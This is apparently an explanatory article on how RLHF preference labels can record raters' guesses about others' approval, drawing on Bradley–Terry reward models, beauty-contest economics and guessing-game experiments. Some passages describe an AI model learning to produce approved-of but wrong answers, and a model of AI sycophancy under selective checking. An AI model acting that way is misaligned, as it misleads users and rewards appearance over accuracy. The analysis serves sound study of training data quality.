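# Preference data that records predicted approval instead of judged quality

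## What a preference label is supposed to measure

A preference label records a person's choice between two answers that an AI model gave to the same request. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these labels and train their models on them, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method assumes that the person choosing, called a rater, labeler or annotator, picked the answer they judged better. But a rater may instead pick the answer they expect other raters, a supervisor or the client to favour, even if they think it is the worse of the two, and the stored record is the same either way.

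Judged quality is the rater's own considered view of which answer is better by the stated standard. Predicted approval is a guess, by a rater or a model, about which answer someone else will favour.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers train on choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material. Developers have not published how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much comes from other AI models.

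### How a choice becomes a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) is the classic account of the procedure. It describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. The team used the pairwise comparisons in these rankings, 36 for a ranking of nine outputs, to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Finally, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

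A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects choices to scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. Then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function of the score gap. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on the method. Conversely, if a share p of raters prefers A, the gap that fits their choices is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

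To fit the reward model, engineers compute the probability that its current scores assign to the rater's choice in each recorded pair. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and training lowers the average loss across pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below.

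A reward model predicts which answer a rater will choose, and Ouyang and colleagues describe theirs that way. Training doesn't use the reason for the choice, and often it doesn't use the strength of the preference either. Lambert notes that an early Anthropic interface let raters mark a preference on an eight-point scale, which training then reduced to which of the two answers they preferred.

### Three questions behind one click

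A rater comparing two responses may be asking which is better, which one other raters will pick, or which one the client or supervisor wants. For many pairs, all three questions have the same answer, so it doesn't matter which one the rater had in mind. The answers differ when the rater notices something others will miss, or dislikes what the client likes.

Sometimes raters are explicitly asked for someone else's view. Coyne (2026) gives examples in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. "Which best fits company policy?" asks about the designers' position, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for a forecast of public opinion. A question that begins "Given what you know" asks for the rater's own judgment. A developer may have good reason to want the forecast, but it is a problem when the developer asks for a judgment, gets a forecast, and records it as a judgment.

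InstructGPT shows how easily preference labels can mix the views of the user, the rater and the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what the user who wrote the prompt had wanted. For the final evaluations, the instructions told contractors to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would "rather receive" from a helpful assistant. But the researchers also wrote the instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and selected contractors partly by how often their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. A contractor could meet that standard by sharing the researchers' taste or by guessing it. The paper acknowledges this, describing the result as alignment to a set of labelers whose preferences reflected their instructions, the people giving them, and the fact that the work was paid.

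Other developers gave raters more discretion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. It is still unclear whether the crowdworkers judged quality or predicted approval, since an intuition about helpfulness can include a guess about what the company wants. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists it as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

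### Keynes's newspaper competition

Economists' standard example of people who choose by forecasting other people's choices comes from Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), which compares professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition. Each entrant picks the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the entrant whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. An entrant who wants to win therefore uses their own taste only as a clue to other people's.

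At the first degree of guessing, an entrant picks the faces they find prettiest. At the second, they pick the faces that average opinion finds prettiest. At the third, they try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes believed some people went on to the fourth, fifth and higher degrees, and laboratory guessing games have since measured how many steps people take. Economists now use the term "beauty contest" for any game in which a player gains by matching the other players.

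Two further remarks by Keynes apply to raters. An investor who believes a share is worth 30 would be foolish to pay 25 for it if they also expect the market to price it at 20 in three months, even if their own estimate is sound. Professionals can also play this game of predicting the market price among themselves, with no naive investors to exploit, while all knowing that the conventional price is baseless. Similarly, every rater on a team could spot the flaw in an answer and still vote for it if each expected the others to.

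The beauty contest analogy applies only when several raters label the same item and something depends on their agreement. Contest entrants win a prize for matching each other's choices, but a rater may have no such stake. To save money, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor, who had no fellow rater to match on those items. If those contractors felt pressure to predict someone else's judgment, it came from the researchers, and a rater can guess what the researchers want even when no one else labels the item.

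### A fluent answer with an error in it

Suppose a user asks a factual question and gets two answers. Answer A is fluent and confident but contains an error. Answer B is plainer and correct. Of the raters who see the pair, 30% check the disputed claim, and 95% of these prefer B. The other 70% go by how the answers read without checking the claim, and 20% of them prefer B.

The figures are invented, but the situation is ordinary. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferring a fluent but wrong answer among the common errors in preference data. Raters also do not always read closely. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues tracked the mouse movements of people doing this task and found that they re-read a response in about half of trials and rarely went back to the prompt.

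An error that a checker finds is a private signal, noticed by that rater alone. Fluency is a public cue because every rater sees it and knows that the others do too. If everyone reports honestly, B gets 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 42.5% of the votes, and the score gap, B minus A, is ln(0.425 / 0.575), or about −0.30. If the checkers instead predict that most raters will choose A and vote A themselves, B keeps only the 14% of votes from raters who did not check, and the gap widens to about −1.82.

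| How the raters vote | Share choosing B | Score gap, B minus A | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters check, and report honestly | 95% | +2.94 | 90.5% |
| 30% check, and all report honestly | 42.5% | −0.30 | 51.1% |
| Half of the checkers who prefer B vote A | 28.3% | −0.93 | 59.5% |
| All checkers vote A | 14% | −1.82 | 75.9% |

When the checkers give up their own judgment, the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree rises from 51% to 76%, as the last column shows. Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of about 73% among their training labelers and called such rates quite high. That figure isn't evidence that their labelers were guessing. But a data buyer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would prefer the fourth batch in the table to the second, even though the fourth holds no trace of what the checkers found and its only votes for B come from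 raters who never noticed the error.

Collecting more labels does not help. Independent errors around a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but a consistent bias in one direction remains, and the reward model learns it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the arithmetic for a different suspected cause, stress and distress among raters. In its illustration, a shift in the vote from 50% to 53% moves the score gap by 0.12. In the checked-error example, B's share falls by 28.5 points and the gap moves by 1.51.

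Training can then enlarge the difference. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's idealised model, changing the score gap between A and B by d multiplies the odds that the trained model writes A rather than B by e^(d/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the trained model writes A rather than B 65% of the time after training on the honest labels and 97% of the time after training on the labels in which the checkers voted A.

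The honest labels also favour A, because most raters sincerely judged by the public cue. A reward model fitted to their choices will score the fluent error above the plain truth, and a language model trained against that score learns to produce what raters approve of, including errors they are unlikely to catch. Predicted approval can therefore replace judged quality either in the rater, who reports a forecast instead of a view, or in the trained model, which can learn to do this from sincere labels. These two problems need different fixes. Freeing checkers to report what they found only moves the gap from −1.82 back to −0.30, so more raters have to check for B to win.

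### Carelessness and missing opinions

Carelessness is another well-known fault in preference data, and it can look similar to predicting the majority. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models it by adding a commitment parameter to the Bradley–Terry formula. At 1 the rater behaves as the formula assumes, and at 0 the rater labels at random. Carelessness therefore pulls every expected vote share towards 50%. In the example, it would raise B's share from 42.5% towards half and lower agreement among raters, whereas predicting the majority lowers B's share and raises agreement.

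Tests of robustness to noise can miss the difference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests reward models on labels corrupted in two ways. One replaces a label with a random draw, to imitate fatigue, misunderstanding or inattention. The other, which the paper calls systematic shift, moves a label one step up or down the scale with equal probability. Neither pushes labels consistently in one direction, so a reward model could withstand both and still learn a consistent bias towards the fluent answer.

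A rater may also have no opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched a public dataset for people who had scored the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classed 25 as non-attitudes, survey researchers' term for answers people give without holding a view. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 cases looked like preferences formed on the spot, as when a neutral reply about a celebrity seems balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers argue against inattention as the explanation because the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks.

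The natural way to test whether a rater has an opinion is to ask the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that a fair part of what such labels record is unstable. A rater who predicts approval would tend to pass this test, because fluency, length and the rater's idea of what the client likes are the same three days later. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks cannot expose raters who understand the criterion differently and apply their own reading steadily. The same is true of a rater who always votes with the expected majority. To detect that, an auditor needs something besides the label, such as a known right answer or a separate report of what the rater personally thinks.

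## Theory: how rewarding agreement changes what a rater reports

The fluent-error example assumed that the checkers would vote with the majority. Economists have worked out when people have a reason to vote with a majority they know is wrong. The reason is usually pay. Anyone whose income depends on another person's opinion, even someone careful and honest, can gain by predicting that opinion.

### An employer with only an opinion to check against

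Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied workers whose employers judge them subjectively. The economist Robin Hanson gives a short version of the model in *Why Yes Men* on Overcoming Bias. An employer wants to know a number, such as the best setting for a machine. A worker can investigate, and the harder they work, the more accurate their finding. The employer also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the employer can reward good work only by paying more when the worker's report comes close to the employer's own estimate.

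Suppose, for illustration, that the employer's estimate has an error variance, or average squared error, of 1. The worker's finding has an error variance of 1 if they work hard and 4 if they coast, and hard work costs them the equivalent of $20. The two errors are independent, and neither person knows anything else about the true number. Pay falls by $10 for each unit of squared distance between the report and the employer's estimate. If the worker reports their finding, the average squared distance is 2 after hard work and 5 after coasting, because the two error variances add up. Hard work therefore earns the worker $30 more on average, which exceeds its $20 cost. The employer gets careful, honest reports even though their own estimate is inaccurate.

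Now suppose the worker picks up a hint about the employer's estimate, perhaps from a remark in a meeting, and the hint has an error variance of 1. The worker earns the most by reporting the best guess at the employer's estimate. After hard work, that guess puts one-third of the weight on the worker's own finding and two-thirds on the hint. The best guess at the true number would reverse these weights. With the hint, hard work brings the report only one-sixth of a unit closer to the employer's estimate, which is worth $1.67, so the worker coasts and puts five-sixths of the weight on the hint.

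As Prendergast argued, the incentive to conform comes from the employer's need to reward effort. Under a flat wage, the worker would gain nothing by slanting the report or by working hard. With a bonus above $120 per unit, the worker would work hard again but would still put two-thirds of the weight on the hint, because the best guess at the employer's estimate is the same at any rate of pay. If the employer eventually learned the true number, they could pay for closeness to that instead, and an honest report would earn the worker the most.

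An employer who knows about the slant can't fully undo it. The employer could cut the error variance to 0.5 by averaging the worker's unslanted finding with their own estimate. With the slanted report, the lowest they can reach is 0.83, even if the worker tried hard, because the report also contains the noise in the hint. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to keep its workers honest by giving up incentive pay, and that the urge to conform is likely to push firms towards centralised decisions.

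Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed the trade-off between effort and truthful reporting by showing that an optimally designed contract can get both from the worker. Their result means that conformity follows from simple rules that reward agreement, and that a better-designed rule might avoid it.

A data company that grades raters against a reviewer's preferred answers uses a simple rule of this kind. The reviewer's opinion corresponds to the employer's estimate, and the rater can get hints about it from the guidelines, corrections to earlier work and colleagues.

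Hanson objects that the model fits real bosses badly. A boss who wanted independent effort would hide their opinion until the last moment, but bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions known. Hanson suggests they do this because their own superiors will judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. A boss may also share an opinion to help the worker. In *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013) modelled a manager who can save the worker from rediscovering what the manager already knows. Sharing that information makes each hour of work more productive but can also make the worker try less hard, so the manager sometimes does better by withholding it. Developers face a similar choice when they write rating guidelines, because detailed guidelines help raters apply the intended standard but also reveal which answers the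 developer likes.

Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found that competition for promotion can produce conformity even without a formula that pays for closeness, when the supervisor holds a strong prior opinion and little information arrives later to correct it. Contract raters competing to stay on a project could be in that position, since often nothing later shows which of their labels were right.

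Selective checking can have a similar effect. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company whose AI model may be less reliable on a user's topic than advertised. The company wants the model to look reliable, but gets no reward for the user's agreement. If the user checks all answers at the same rate, the company does best by having the model exaggerate, because a well-informed source would give answers that differ sharply from what the user already believes. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company does best by moving some answers towards the user's belief, because the user checks those answers less and a check tends to expose a less reliable model.

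If a reviewer re-examines only the labels that look odd, raters could have the same reason to avoid odd labels. The comparison is inexact because the company Cheng and Reshidi describe commits in advance to a reporting policy that the user knows, and a rater makes no such commitment.

### Payment for matching another rater

An employer with several workers can also pay each one for agreeing with the others. The simplest version, output agreement, pays a fixed amount if two workers give the same report on the same item and nothing if they differ. A rater comparing answers A and B earns more by voting for the answer the other rater is more likely to choose. The rater's own opinion helps only as evidence of how the other will vote.

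In the fluent-error example, B is the correct answer and gets 42.5% of the votes if everyone reports honestly. Suppose each rater earns $1 for matching another rater drawn at random from the group. A checker who knows these figures expects to earn 42.5 cents by voting for B and 57.5 cents by voting for A, so an honest vote for B costs 15 cents. Once all the checkers have switched to A, B's share falls to 14%, and a vote for B costs 72 cents. Voting for B would have earned more from the start only if more than 40% of the raters had checked the claim and reported what they found.

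Even a group in which everyone checks can settle on the wrong answer. Suppose all the raters vote for the longer answer. Each of them matches the others every time and earns the full dollar, while a rater who votes differently earns nothing. This is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing only their own vote. Voting for the more confident answer, or for the one on the left, would work equally well, even if every rater privately thought it was worse. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, proved that under output agreement it is always an equilibrium for everyone to give the same report whatever they have seen. A data buyer might notice raters who always clicked on the left, but raters who always chose the longer answer would be harder to spot because their clicks would vary from pair to pair.

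*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists output agreement among the methods that can elicit truthful opinions when nobody knows the right answer. The standard argument assumes that each rater has the impression that either A or B is better. If another rater is more likely than not to share that impression, whichever it is, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that a rater who expects the others to report honestly has no reason to lie.

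Frongillo and colleagues showed that this argument is fragile when impressions come in degrees. In their example, each person's impression is a number, the sum of a shared part and a personal part, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In a comparison, the number can stand for how much better the rater thinks B is than A. Voting for B whenever the number is above 0 is an equilibrium. But suppose people start voting for B only above 0.1. A rater at 0.11 now thinks another rater is slightly more likely to be below the threshold than above it, and so switches to A. The threshold rises, raters just above it switch too, and eventually everyone votes for A.

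A public cue can start this slide without any initial mistake. In the same set-up, suppose everyone knows that raters favour A by 0.5 on average on pairs like this one, because A is more fluent. A rater's best guess at someone else's view is then halfway between their own view and −0.5. If the others vote honestly, a vote for B is more likely to be rewarded than a vote for A only when the rater's own view favours B by more than 0.5. Economists call someone who reasons this way a level-1 player. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on.

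| How the raters reason | How far a rater must favour B before voting for it | Share voting for B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest voting | 0 | 36% |
| Level 1 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Level 2 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Level 3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |

At level 3, almost every rater who thinks B is better votes for A. Under Frongillo and colleagues' condition, there is only one equilibrium in which raters' views still affect their votes, and in it they vote for B whenever A's lead is smaller than its usual 0.5. Those votes wouldn't record which answer the raters thought was better either, since a rater who thought A was better by less than 0.5 would vote for B. Economists have designed other payment rules to fix output agreement. Most of these rules use reports on other items or ask raters to predict their peers' answers.

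### When raters care about both merit and agreement

Most raters probably care about more than matching other people. They may take pride in their work, or expect someone to check some of it. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want both to be right and to be close to everyone else. Morris and Shin built the model in the spirit of Keynes's beauty contest, with investors and central banks in mind.

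In the model, a large number of players each choose a number, called an action. A player loses the square of the distance between their action and the truth, multiplied by 1 − r. They also compete to be close to the other players' actions, and this contest has a weight of r. The contest is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the others lose. For raters, the truth is the merit of an answer and the action is the score they give it. The best action is then

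action = (1 − r) × expected merit + r × expected average action

At r = 0, players care only about merit. As r approaches 1, they care almost entirely about matching.

Each player sees a private signal, equal to the true merit plus the player's own error, and a public cue, equal to the true merit plus an error shared by all players. All players know that they all see the cue. The errors are independent and normally distributed. The prior is diffuse, meaning that before seeing any evidence the players consider no value of merit more likely than another. If the signal and the cue are equally precise, the best estimate of merit is halfway between them.

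Suppose a fluent answer reads like an 8 out of 10, but a rater's own checking suggests a 4. A rater who cares only about merit weights the two equally and gives it a 6. Let r be 0.5, and suppose the rater expects everyone else to score on merit alone. In a large group, the others' private errors cancel out, so their average score will be halfway between the true merit and the fluency cue of 8. The rater's best estimate of the true merit is 6, so they expect an average of 7. Their best score is then 6.5, halfway between 6 and 7, which lowers the weight on their own checking from 0.5 to 0.375.

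By the same calculation, if everyone else puts a weight of w on their private signal, the rater's best weight at the next level is (1 − r + r × w) / 2. Applying this formula repeatedly, starting from 0.5, gives the weights in the table.

| How the rater reasons | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concern for others | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Level 1 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Level 2 | 0.344 | 0.174 | 0.125 |
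| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0 |

Morris and Shin proved that the game has only one equilibrium when r is below 1. The equilibrium weight on the private signal is β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r)), where β is the precision of the private signal, α is the precision of the cue, and precision is one divided by the error variance. When r = 0.5 and the two precisions are equal, the weight is one-third, and the rater in the example scores the answer 6.67. Three-quarters of the drop in weight from 0.5 to 0.333 happens at level 1, so the distortion doesn't require raters to think many steps ahead. Guessing-game experiments have tested how well people's choices fit these weights.

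The weight on the private signal falls because each further guess about other people relies more on the cue everyone can see. The rater gives the private signal half the weight when estimating merit, a quarter when estimating the average estimate, and an eighth when estimating what others think the average estimate is. These steps correspond to the degrees of guessing that Keynes described. With more steps, the weight on the private signal approaches zero and the rater relies almost entirely on the shared cue.

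Morris and Shin's model keeps r below 1. If r were exactly 1, the weight on the private signal would halve with each level, approaching zero. In the example, the score would go from 6 to 7, 7.5 and 7.75, toward the cue's 8. Merit would no longer matter, so any other number that all the players could settle on would also be an equilibrium, as under output agreement.

### Averaging many raters

The model also shows how much error remains when a data buyer averages several raters' scores. Suppose n raters each put a weight of w on their private signal and 1 − w on the cue, and that the signal and the cue each have an error variance of 1. The average of their scores has an error variance of

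w² / n + (1 − w)²

As the buyer adds raters, the first term shrinks but the second stays the same, because it comes from the cue's error, which all the raters share. The second term depends on the square of the weight on the cue, so raising that weight from one-half to two-thirds increases the term from 0.25 to 0.44.

| Weight on the private signal | 1 rater | 10 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
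| 0.5 (no concern for others) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.333 (equilibrium at r = 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0 (equilibrium at r = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A hundred raters at the r = 0.5 equilibrium are only slightly more accurate than a single rater who cares only about merit. But they would look more reliable to the buyer. The standard deviation of their scores around the group average falls from 0.5 to 0.33, because they all rely more on the same cue.

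Honest best estimates aren't ideal for averaging either, because every rater includes the same cue and its error. Morris and Shin calculated the weight that makes the average most accurate. With ten raters, and a cue as precise as each private signal, that weight is 10/11 on the private signal, which lowers the average's error variance to 0.09. A buyer who plans to average scores would therefore prefer each rater to report mainly what they found themselves.

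Svensson (2005), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that more public information does harm in Morris and Shin's model only in very special circumstances. Morris and Shin measure welfare by how close individual actions are to the truth. By that measure, making the public cue more precise does harm only if r is above 0.5 and the private signal is more than eight times as precise as the cue. When the two are equally precise, Svensson noted, people do better with the cue than without it.

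But a developer who averages labels cares about the accuracy of the average, which seeing the cue does not always improve. At r = 0.5 and equal precision, two raters' average score is equally accurate whether or not they see the cue. With three or more raters, the average would be more accurate if none of them saw the cue and each reported their private signal. Developers can rarely hide a cue such as fluency, because it is part of the answer.

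In the model so far, every rater receives a private signal without effort. Real raters have to spend time checking claims or running code to get one. Morris and Shin remark that a player who gives private information less weight also has less reason to put effort into acquiring it. Paying for agreement could therefore make raters check less, as well as report less of what they find. In the fluent-error example, fewer than 30% of raters would then look for the error.

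### Applying the model to rating work

In rating work, r is how much a rater stands to gain from agreeing with others relative to being right. Bonuses for matching the majority and the threat of removal for frequent disagreement would raise r, while checks against trusted answers would lower it. The private signal might be a false citation, or a bug that appeared when the rater ran the code. Public cues include length, fluency, confident tone and the user's stated belief. When each item gets only one label, as most InstructGPT comparisons did, the opinion the rater expects a supervisor to hold can replace the expected average action.

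Morris and Shin's players can choose any number, but most raters choose between two answers, so a small change in the weights often doesn't change the label. Suppose a rater votes for whichever answer comes out ahead after weighing the private evidence against the cue. With equal weights, they vote against the cue if the private evidence is stronger. At the r = 0.5 equilibrium, they do so only if it is more than twice as strong. Agreement pay would then change votes only on close calls. But all-or-nothing pay for matching can have a much stronger effect. In the earlier output agreement example, it eliminated nearly all votes for B in three steps of reasoning. The weights therefore don't predict how many preference labels would change.

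The model also assumes that every rater's private signal is equally good, but raters differ in skill and many don't check at all. These differences can increase the pressure on skilled raters to follow the cue. Suppose r is 0.5, but only 30% of raters have a private signal and the rest report the cue. The informed raters then expect an average closer to the cue, so their equilibrium weight on their own finding falls from 0.33 to 0.27. The model doesn't cover cases where skilled raters don't know how skilled the others are.

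The biggest gap is that outsiders seldom know the pay rules, so they usually can't calculate r for a real rating project. The rules may also reward agreement less smoothly than the formula assumes. Under an agreement cutoff like InstructGPT's, a rater well above the line could disagree on some items without falling below it, while one close to it might feel strong pressure to agree on every item. The theory predicts that stronger rewards for agreement will push reports towards public cues, and that raters with no stake in agreement have no such reason to change their reports. Experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is in practice.

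### Raters who want to steer the model

A rater may also misreport because they care about how the AI model will behave. Suppose a developer averages ten scores, and one rater thinks an answer deserves a 6 but expects the other nine to average 5. An honest 6 would give an average of 5.1, but reporting a 10 would raise it to 5.5, which is closer to what the rater wants. Raters who try to steer the model therefore exaggerate their differences from the group. A rater paid for agreement would instead lower their score towards 5, which hides the difference.

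In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied raters who try to steer the trained model. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting. The researchers proved that two existing methods for learning from people with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, they showed, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, this rater disagrees strongly with the others and gains outsized influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

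Making a method strategyproof can worsen its results. With k raters, any such method can do k times worse than the best achievable result, measured by the raters' average satisfaction. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed outcomes. In some cases, either approach will please almost nobody.

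Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise without payments. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the answers, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. It then picks the behaviour that scores best under cautious assumptions. Using the median limits what a rater can gain by exaggerating. In the scoring example, if the other raters were all at or below 6, a 10 would move the median no further than an honest 6. The researchers proved that the method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and labels grow. The proof requires that preferences depend additively on known features, that the AI model can adjust each feature independently, and that each rater's labels cover a wide enough range of behaviour.

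Related work also treats raters as voters with a stake in the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how standard training can give raters a reason to misreport by acting like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option credit for each rival it beats. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule. This rule follows the preferences of one participant chosen at random, so nobody gains by misreporting their own.

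None of these remedies would stop raters from predicting approval, because a rater paid to match others still has a reason to match them, however the developer combines the labels. If most raters lean towards the same cue, the median leans towards it too, and random dictatorship would pick one of the slanted reports.

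## Guessing-game experiments on reasoning about others

When raters are paid for agreement, how much their reports are distorted depends partly on how many steps ahead they think about other people. Economists measure those steps with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A level-1 player has no idea what the others will do, and might expect an average of 50 and pick 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. The picks shrink with each level, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

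### Two-thirds of the average

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play this game for four rounds. The winner of each round got 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. After every round, the players saw all the numbers, the average and the target. Four groups, 67 people in all, aimed at two-thirds of the average. Other groups aimed at half or four-thirds of it.

In the first round of the two-thirds game, the average guess was 37, and nobody picked 0. Almost half the players picked numbers near 33 or 22, and at most 10% picked lower numbers. Stopping there was sensible, because the best guess would have been about 25, and a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost. When the target was half the average, the average guess fell to 27, so players were responding to the rule and not picking at random.

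The groups' median guesses in the two-thirds game fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. Nagel found little sign that players were learning to reason more deeply. The most common choice in each later round was still two steps down, measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50. Most players kept taking about two steps, each time from a lower starting point. A simple learning rule also explained 73% of the adjustments by players who hadn't won: those who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower next time, and vice versa.

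We can learn little about ratings from this game alone, because its numbers have no merit apart from the players' guesses. A number is good only if it is close to the target those guesses set, so nobody gives up a judgment by following the crowd. A rater, by contrast, has read an answer and may have a view of it. Nagel also pointed out that Keynes's newspaper competition corresponds to aiming at the average itself. An experimenter can't count the steps of reasoning in that version, because every step from 50 leads back to 50.

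### Adding something to be right about

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, ran a two-player version of the Morris–Shin model, in which players want both to be right and to match each other. Their 288 participants were mainly students in Strasbourg. In each round, a computer drew a hidden number between 50 and 450 for each pair. Each player saw a private signal and a public signal shared with their partner, both within 10 of the hidden number, and then picked a number.

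The treatments differed in how players lost points. Players lost points only for distance from the hidden number at r = 0, only for distance from their partner's choice at r = 1, and for both at r = 0.25 and r = 0.5. After each round, the players learned the hidden number, their partner's choice and their own score, and then got a new partner at random.

The private signal and the cue were equally precise, so a player who cares only about accuracy should give each a weight of 0.5. The table compares the average weight players gave their private signal with the weights for equilibrium and for a level-1 player, who best-responds to someone aiming only for accuracy. For treatments of ten or more rounds, the average covers only the second half.

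| Weight on matching (r) | Measured, first 12 sessions | Measured, 6 later sessions | Level 1 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | not tested | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0 |

As the theory predicts, players moved towards the cue as matching became more important, but by much less than equilibrium requires. At r = 0.5, they covered only about a fifth to a third of the distance from honest reporting to equilibrium. Most groups moved less than a level-1 player would. Cornand and Heinemann number the levels one higher, so they call this behaviour below level 2. At r = 0.25 and r = 0.5, choices showed no trend towards equilibrium, even though some groups played 30 rounds with feedback after each one.

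In the earlier example, an honest rater scores the fluent answer 6, and a rater in equilibrium at r = 0.5 scores it 6.67. A rater with the measured weights would score it between 6.1 and 6.2. If a buyer averaged a hundred such raters, the error variance would be about 0.29 to 0.32, compared with 0.25 for honest raters and 0.45 in equilibrium.

The effect was far stronger at r = 1, where players earned nothing for being right. The weight on the private signal fell to about a fifth. Players still used the signal, even though their partner couldn't see it and using it made a match less likely.

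### Overestimating what others have noticed

To find the reason, Cornand and Heinemann directly asked players to estimate both the hidden number and their partner's estimate of it. Under the theory, the right weight on a player's own signal is 0.5 for the first estimate and 0.25 for the second, because a guess about someone else's estimate should rely more on the shared cue.

In the later sessions, players answered these questions before playing any matching game. They gave their own signal a weight of 0.51 in the first estimate, which is about right, and 0.43 in the second, which is far too high. They assumed that their partner saw things much as they did. A rater who has found an error could make the same mistake and overestimate how many other raters found it. This would help the developer, because the rater would have less reason to vote against what they know.

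The mistake explains only part of the result. For the games that rewarded both accuracy and matching, Cornand and Heinemann calculated how much weight players would have put on their private signal if they had made the mistake but otherwise reasoned without limit. In 22 of 24 groups, the real players put more weight on it, so they also seem to have reasoned only a few steps ahead.

The order of the games also made a difference. In the first twelve sessions, players had ten rounds of pure matching, with both a private signal and a cue, before the mixed games. Those who then played at r = 0.5 initially gave their private signal a weight of 0.42. In the later sessions, the ten rounds of pure matching before the r = 0.5 game used only one kind of signal, either private or public, and the initial weight was 0.48. At the end of the first twelve sessions, players' estimates of the hidden number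 also leaned slightly towards the cue, with a weight of 0.47 on the private signal compared with 0.51 at the start. This shift in estimates was small, and it was statistically significant between group averages but not between individuals. Still, it raises the possibility that raters who have worked under agreement pay bring the habit to projects that don't use it.

### When players follow a recognisable level

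A group's average can suggest a level of reasoning that few of its members use. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, therefore analyzed each player separately. Their 60 participants, typically undergraduates at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, played 60 rounds in groups of four, with values of r from 0.15 to 0.95. In two treatments, each player had a private signal and a public cue. In the other two, everyone saw both pieces of information. To make the game more like the classic guessing game, the researchers had players in all but one treatment try to match half of the others' average.

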